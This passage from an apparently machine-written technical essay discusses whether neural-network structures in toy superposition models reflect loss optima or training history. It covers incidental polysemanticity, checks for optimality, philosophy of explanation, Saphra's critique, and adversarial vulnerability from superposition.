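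The difference was clearer on a harder task, in which the networks had to output the absolute value of each feature. Networks with more monosemantic neurons had lower losses on this task, so the others had missed a better solution, as in the pentagon example, rather than found an equally good one. Negative starting biases were not enough without either a higher learning rate or a slower decay of the biases.

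### Neurons shared by chance

*Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report by Lecomte and others, shows how features can end up sharing neurons by chance in a version of the toy autoencoder with at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n). Exactly one feature is active at a time, always at full strength, and the model has no biases. The training loss includes a penalty of γ times the sum of the hidden neurons' absolute activations.

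In this model, two features are never active together, so they can share a neuron without increasing the loss if their weights have opposite signs, as in an antipodal pair. The loss is therefore equally low whether every feature has its own neuron or some neurons represent two.

The starting weights largely determine which of these solutions training reaches. Each feature begins with small random weights on all the neurons. The reconstruction error makes a weight w grow at a rate proportional to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight at the same rate. Ignoring interference and a constant factor, the weight of feature i on a neuron grows only if

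|w| > γ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

Weights below a threshold shrink to zero. The threshold rises as the arrow's length approaches 1, until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

Two features have their largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. In half of these cases the weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and at least one of them loses its place on that neuron. In the other half, both can stay. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

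n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and four in a network with 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the number of shared neurons agreed well with the formula. With 16,384 neurons, 64 for each feature, the expected number is still about one.

The formula comes from the random starting weights and the course of training, and it predicts the number of shared neurons without comparing the losses of different solutions.

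A reader commented on the report that the result probably depends on features never being active together. If two features that share a neuron are sometimes active together, they cause errors that separate neurons would avoid, and training might move them to separate neurons. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They had not tested how many shared neurons remain when features occur together.

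Another limitation is that the penalty on activations is not common in practice. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper on the same effect, reports that noise in the neurons can also cause it. For networks that already have neurons shared by two features, Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming ones and continuing training, so that each copy might specialise in one feature. They did not report trying this.

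### Checking whether training reached the optimum

As Shi and colleagues point out, a phase diagram drawn from trained networks shows the solutions that training reached, which need not be optimal. The following checks help to find out whether they are:

1. **Compare the trained loss with the theoretical one.** For the six features, a loss of 0.069 instead of 0.048 shows at once that the network has missed the hexagon. If the minimum is unknown, the loss of a hand-built solution can take its place. A trained network with a higher loss has not reached the optimum. An equal loss, as in the networks that matched the Persian rug, is encouraging but does not rule out a better solution that nobody has built.

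2. **Start from the hand-built solution.** A little noise is necessary, because otherwise the network could remain at a saddle. If the loss falls and the structure changes, the hand-built solution was not the optimum. If the network stays there while random starts end at higher losses, the calculation may be right and training may be at fault. When Neubauer and Assis started from the hexagon in denser data, some networks changed to four arrows, as one would expect if the hexagon was no longer optimal. In their densest data, runs from the hexagon ended at losses of about 0.15 and 0.25, so even this start can lead to a poor solution.

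3. **Restart many times.** If 5% of random starts lead to the optimum, ten runs will all miss it about 60% of the time, and 60 runs about 5% of the time. The learning rate and the size of the starting weights and biases should vary too, since a thousand runs with the same unsuitable settings could all fail for the same reason.

4. **Train for longer, and measure the structure as well as the loss.** When some features were much rarer than others, Jermyn and colleagues saw the number of monosemantic neurons rise long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. The rarest features were probably still being learned, but they contributed too little to the loss for this to show. It also helps to include a network whose optimum is obvious, such as Bal's with a dimension for every feature.

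5. **Report all runs as well as the best one.** The run with the lowest loss is the best guide to the optimum, but the full set shows what training usually produces. Elhage and colleagues, for example, displayed only the best of 1,000 runs for one set of networks.

The results of these checks also help to identify the cause:

| Cause | Loss compared with the minimum | Effect of longer training | Effect of other starts |
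|---|---|---|---|
| Worse critical point | Higher | None | Some runs reach a lower loss |
| Training stopped too early | Higher, sometimes only slightly | The loss falls or the structure changes | Little help without more steps |
| Several equally good optima | Equal | None | Same loss, different structure |
| Neurons shared by chance | Equal if the features never occur together | Usually none | Different features share neurons |

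The first two causes can be hard to tell apart. A network that is leaving a saddle very slowly may show no change in as much extra training as the researcher can run. If runs from other starting weights reach a lower loss, the researcher knows that the network missed the optimum, but not whether it would have reached it with more training.

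## What an optimum can explain about a network that did not reach it

The two-feature model shows that a network's loss can be very close to the minimum without its structure being close to the optimal one.

### Two structures with the same loss

When the second feature has importance I = 0.25 and each feature is active with probability p = 0.4, a network that ignores feature 2 and a network that stores both features in opposite directions each have a loss of exactly 1/30. But feature 2 has no arrow in the first network and a full-length arrow in the second.

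The same problem arises when the two losses are only close. For I = 0.25, the antipodal loss is p/0.4 times the loss from ignoring feature 2. If "near the minimum" means within 10% of the better candidate's loss, both structures qualify for p between about 0.36 and 0.44, so knowing that a network is near the minimum doesn't tell us which one it learned.

Neither candidate is exactly a minimum of the model without biases. If the weights settle into the minimum nearest each candidate, the tie moves to about p = 0.43, between roughly W = [0.98, 0.11], which hardly stores feature 2, and W = [1.07, −0.75], which stores most of it. A better calculation can move the tie but not remove it, because wherever the global minimum jumps from one structure to another as p changes, the two structures must have equal losses.

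Large networks have the same problem. At three quarters of the critical width that Guo and colleagues derived, the optimum and the solution that represents everything differ in a quarter of their features, but their losses differ by only about 6%.

### What would make the inference valid

The inference works if the loss has a single minimum θ* and is known to curve upwards around it. Suppose that the curvature is at least μ in every direction, all the way from the minimum to the trained weights θ. Then

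‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ √(2(L(θ) − L(θ*)) / μ)

Fitting a linear readout to fixed features meets this condition if the loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, because the penalty alone adds a curvature of 2λ. With λ = 0.01, if the loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum, the weights are within 0.1 of the optimal weights. The bound is weak because it scales with the square root of the loss gap, so reducing it tenfold requires a gap a hundred times smaller.

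The toy autoencoder fails this condition in two ways. Its loss can have several minima, and rotating all the arrows leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero. Measuring lengths and angles instead of weights removes the direction of zero curvature, but there can still be several minima.

An optimum can also explain the structure of a network that did not reach it if the network's loss exceeds the minimum by much less than the loss of any rival structure does. In a linear autoencoder with variances of 3, 2 and 1 and one hidden dimension, the minimum loss is 3, and an output direction at an angle ψ to the first component gives a loss of at least 3 + sin²ψ. A trained loss of 3.05 therefore guarantees that the direction is within 13° of the optimal one. If the second variance were 2.99 instead of 2, the same excess of 0.05 would allow any angle up to 90°.

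"Every rival" includes weights that nobody has thought of. For six features in two dimensions, with one feature active at a time, the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and the better pentagon has a loss of 0.0618. A network with a loss of 0.050 is therefore at neither pentagon. To conclude that it is nearly a hexagon, one would also have to show that every arrangement not close to a hexagon has a loss above 0.050, including arrangements that are not critical points.

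### Claims that do not need attainment

If neither condition holds, an analysis of the optimum can still support more modest claims about the trained network.

The most modest claim is that the structure is a critical point. This explains why the structure persists, but not why training arrived at it. It can still imply exact numbers, such as the spare bias of 1/12 in the better pentagon, even though the pentagon isn't the best solution. The rule that features sharing dimensions have equal marginal benefits is also a condition for a critical point, so a network can satisfy it at a saddle. The claim requires a gradient close to zero, which a flat loss curve doesn't establish. For GPT-2, the measured gradient hardly fell during training, so even this claim remains unproved for such a model.

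A structure can also be optimal under added constraints, as with the tied transformer that got stuck on the two-symbol chain. In the reduced model, training cannot make the feed-forward weight w negative if it starts at zero or above. When w is not negative, the model does best by ignoring the last symbol, which is what the transformer did. The constraint is credible because it follows from the equations of training. If someone had inferred it from the failed run, it would be open to Gould and Lewontin's complaint that one can always save an optimality explanation by adding another trade-off.

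The training procedure can add constraints of this kind too. Simon and colleagues describe how a network trained with extremely small weight decay for unlimited time first minimises the loss, then shrinks its weights as far as it can without raising the loss. An analysis of the loss alone would miss this preference for small weights among those that fit equally well. The curvature penalty for training on the full dataset works similarly. Theorists have derived comparable corrections for training on random batches only in special cases.

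Another claim is that when the data change, the network's structure changes in the same direction as the optimum. McCoy and colleagues needed only this claim for their predictions about GPT-4. It can hold even when training does not reach the optimum, as the attention layer studied by Arnaboldi and colleagues shows. As the task became more positional, training switched from the semantic to the positional solution. The global minimum makes the same switch, but at a different point.

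The optimum can explain how a network that did not reach it changes with the data only if the network's distance from the optimum stays roughly the same. Bal's half-trained networks violated this condition. More features seemed to share dimensions as the features became rarer, although the optimum had no sharing. Some predictions of this type remain untested. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons on each input, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this.

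Finally, the minimum loss limits a network's performance however it is trained. For example, no model can predict the two-symbol chain with switching probabilities of 0.8 at a loss below 0.500 nats. Establishing such a limit requires a proof or an exact solution. The loss of the best of a few candidates is only an upper bound on the minimum, whereas a limit on performance requires a lower bound.

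Limits on width work the same way. Shi and colleagues cite Adler and Shavit's result on networks that compute many logical ANDs, each of which checks whether two particular features are both active. If only a fixed number of features are active at once, storing d answers takes a width of order log d. But a network design of fixed depth and precision needs a width of order √(d log d) if it must be able to compute any ordered list of d ANDs. For a million ANDs, ignoring constant factors, that is about 14 dimensions for storage and 3,700 for computation. The second figure applies only to a design that must handle every such list, so a network built for one list could be narrower.

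### Is a phase diagram a causal explanation?

The philosopher James Woodward holds that a causal explanation shows what its subject depends on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, his account requires a generalisation that links a cause to an effect and implies how the effect would change if someone intervened on the cause. An intervention changes the cause and can influence the effect only through that cause, as in a randomised experiment.

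A phase diagram links the sparsity and importance of the features to the structure of the network. A researcher can set the sparsity by changing one number in the program that generates the data. Elhage and colleagues did this when they made one feature of the pentagon rarer until the best network no longer represented it.

On this account, it doesn't matter that the diagram leaves out the path of the weights. The encyclopedia applies the same reasoning to the sex ratio. Sober regarded the equilibrium explanation as non-causal, but for an interventionist, the resources needed to raise sons and daughters are a cause because changing them would change the equilibrium.

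The case for a non-causal reading starts from the mathematical fact that, given the loss and the data, a particular set of weights minimises the loss. No experiment could change this fact. Woodward himself counts some explanations as non-causal for this reason, even when we can intervene on the factors they cite. His example is the city of Königsberg, where no walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Engineers could have added a bridge, but whether a given layout allows such a walk is a matter of mathematics.

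The two readings answer different questions. The calculation completely answers the mathematical question of why the pentagon minimises the loss. Explaining why a particular trained network contains a pentagon also requires the fact that training reached that minimum. Whether it does depends on the optimiser, the starting weights and the length of training, all of which a researcher can change. The causal reading is therefore the better one for trained networks, and it includes the mathematical derivation as one step. If training did not reach the optimum, the derivation is still correct, but the step connecting it to the network is missing.

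Performance limits are closer to the bridges example because they explain why something is impossible, which the encyclopedia describes as typical of non-causal explanations. Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, also considers explanations that work by showing what is irrelevant. The hand-built Persian rug fits this description because it showed that the exact pattern of overlaps makes no difference to the loss.

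Testing whether sparsity changes a network by moving the optimum requires care, because sparsity can also have other effects. Making features rarer moves the optimum, but if the number of training steps is fixed, it also gives the network fewer examples of each feature. To attribute a change to the optimum, a researcher has to rule out this second effect by training for longer. A clean intervention is even harder in a language model, because removing half of the French text from the training data would also remove French names, places and opinions.

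Woodward's account also gives a reason to prefer some extensions of the toy models to others. An explanation becomes deeper when it covers more of the factors the result depends on, not merely when it applies to more systems. For example, finding that the boundary at p = 2I/(1 + I) moves when features are always 0 or 1 deepens the explanation because it reveals another factor. The explanation of pentagons in one architecture would not become deeper if they were also found in a second.

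Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a stricter standard. They require an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and contrast this with explanations by purpose or by general law. A phase diagram doesn't meet their standard because it leaves out everything between the data and the final weights. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats explanations of how a system computes as causal in Woodward's sense. Under that approach, mechanistic accounts and phase diagrams are both causal explanations, but a mechanistic account predicts the effect of editing a weight, while a phase diagram predicts the effect of changing the data and retraining.

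### Saphra's objection

In a 2023 essay for The Gradient, Saphra criticizes methods that examine only the final state of a model and ignore how it developed. She calls this approach "interpretability creationism" and compares its results to just-so stories, such as the tale of how the leopard got its spots, which give a trait a purpose without any knowledge of evolution. The criticism applies even more strongly to a loss-optimal analysis, because the researcher can derive the structure that minimizes the loss without looking at any network.

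Besides leftovers like the tailbone, her essay describes two other kinds of structure. Some depended on structures that formed first, as a complex eye depends on earlier light sensing, and others are side effects that never had a function. Early in training, language models behave much like simple models that count short word sequences, and they pick up linguistic patterns later, so a trained model could plausibly contain leftovers from the first stage.

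In an example from her own work, text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently. Her team suspected that each cluster was a separate basin of the loss, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that were still moving towards the other. The final weights alone could not distinguish these explanations, so the team compared several stages of training. Networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it over time, which supported the idea of basins, although some other networks did move to the better cluster.

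The best reply is that when almost all starting weights lead to the same minimum, as theorists have proved for linear autoencoders and for the one-layer model of neural collapse, describing one training run doesn't help explain what all the runs have in common. Sober made the same point about the sex ratio. A network at an optimum can contain vestigial structure only if removing it would not lower the training loss. Image classifiers do better without their single-class neurons, but this doesn't refute the claim, because a structure can worsen performance on new images without raising the training loss.

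Saphra concedes that some simple claims about trained models need no training history, and that causal claims need interventions as well as observation. Simon and colleagues give the reply some support by citing evidence that networks with different random starts, and even different architectures, often learn similar representations. They also warn that the degree of similarity depends on how one measures it.

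The reply fails whenever different starting weights lead to different structures. In the networks of Lecomte and others, random starting weights determined how many neurons two features shared, so nobody could have predicted that number from the optimum. For language models, nobody knows which structures depend on the starting weights. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that researchers rarely get access to intermediate stages of large proprietary models, and even more rarely to more than one training run. Until they get that access, her objection stands for those models, and anyone who explains their structure by an optimum is assuming that training history doesn't matter.

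### The case for solvable models

Simon and colleagues defend solvable models while agreeing with Saphra about training. They compare these models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to build intuition about more complex systems. A solvable model is meant to reveal mechanisms that researchers can then look for in realistic networks. Theorists can also test their theories against it, since a complete theory of deep learning would have to cover the simple cases.

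Deep linear networks are solvable and reproduce several behaviors of real networks, including long plateaus, sudden transitions and a strong dependence on the starting weights. Another solvable model is a network's linear approximation around its starting weights. It predicts the test error of some networks accurately, but it leaves out feature learning and often overestimates how much data a real network needs. Simon and colleagues see many separate results but no common framework for models that are nonlinear in both the data and the weights, such as the toy autoencoder.

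Defenders of these models argue that a theory of one component can be useful without a theory of the whole, in reply to the objection that the models are far too primitive to explain a language model. One such theory gives a rule for scaling the learning rate with width, so that engineers can tune it on narrow networks and use it on wide ones.

The hope for a theory of neural networks is a better argument for solving models of training than for calculating optima, because the theory would describe how weights change. Its proponents want it to play the role that evolution plays in biology. They expect it to describe coarse averages and to fail in many small, hand-crafted cases. By that standard, the pentagon is a poor guide to large networks, and the gain, bias and typical overlap in a network with thousands of features are better targets.

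### How a structure could arise and how it did

The comparison with physics is imperfect because the hydrogen atom is a model within quantum mechanics, which experiments have confirmed many times. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, call such models embedded. The model of a planet orbiting a lone sun is another example, and Fisher's sex-ratio argument appears to be one within evolutionary theory.

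They call a toy model autonomous if it has no such theory behind it. Their main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people on a grid move if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour. The grid soon becomes segregated, although nobody wants segregation. The model shows that mild preferences could produce a segregated city, but it doesn't show that they did so in a real city such as Chicago.

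*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which give a mechanism that could produce an outcome, from how-actually explanations, which give the mechanism that produced it. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that embedded models can provide how-actually explanations under certain conditions, and that some autonomous models provide only how-possibly explanations.

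Because no confirmed theory connects the toy autoencoder to language models, it shows only how superposition could arise in them, much as Schelling's grid model shows how segregation could arise. For small trained autoencoders, it can show how superposition actually arose, because the model and its subject are the same network and a researcher can check every premise.

Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about neurons that respond to several unrelated features. These neurons could result from a shortage of dimensions, but also from perpendicular feature directions that don't line up with the neurons, or from redundancy due to noise in training. Nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. The observation itself is also less certain than it seems, because when researchers looked for a common theme in the inputs that most strongly activate a direction, they found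 one about as often for random directions as for real neurons.

The evidence is stronger for adversarial vulnerability, the tendency of networks to fail after tiny, chosen changes to their input. With superposition, an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up at one output. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy model became more than three times as vulnerable. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments by Stevinson and others on small classifiers with a narrow layer. Successful attacks pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from the overlaps between classes, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When Stevinson's team widened the layer until every class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

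That experiment is an intervention of the kind Woodward requires, and it shows that a shortage of dimensions can cause the vulnerability in these classifiers. Whether it does so in ordinary deep networks is unresolved. If superposition is the cause, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition. One proxy for the number of features per dimension fell in toy models after such training, but another, based on sparse autoencoders, sometimes rose as networks became more robust.
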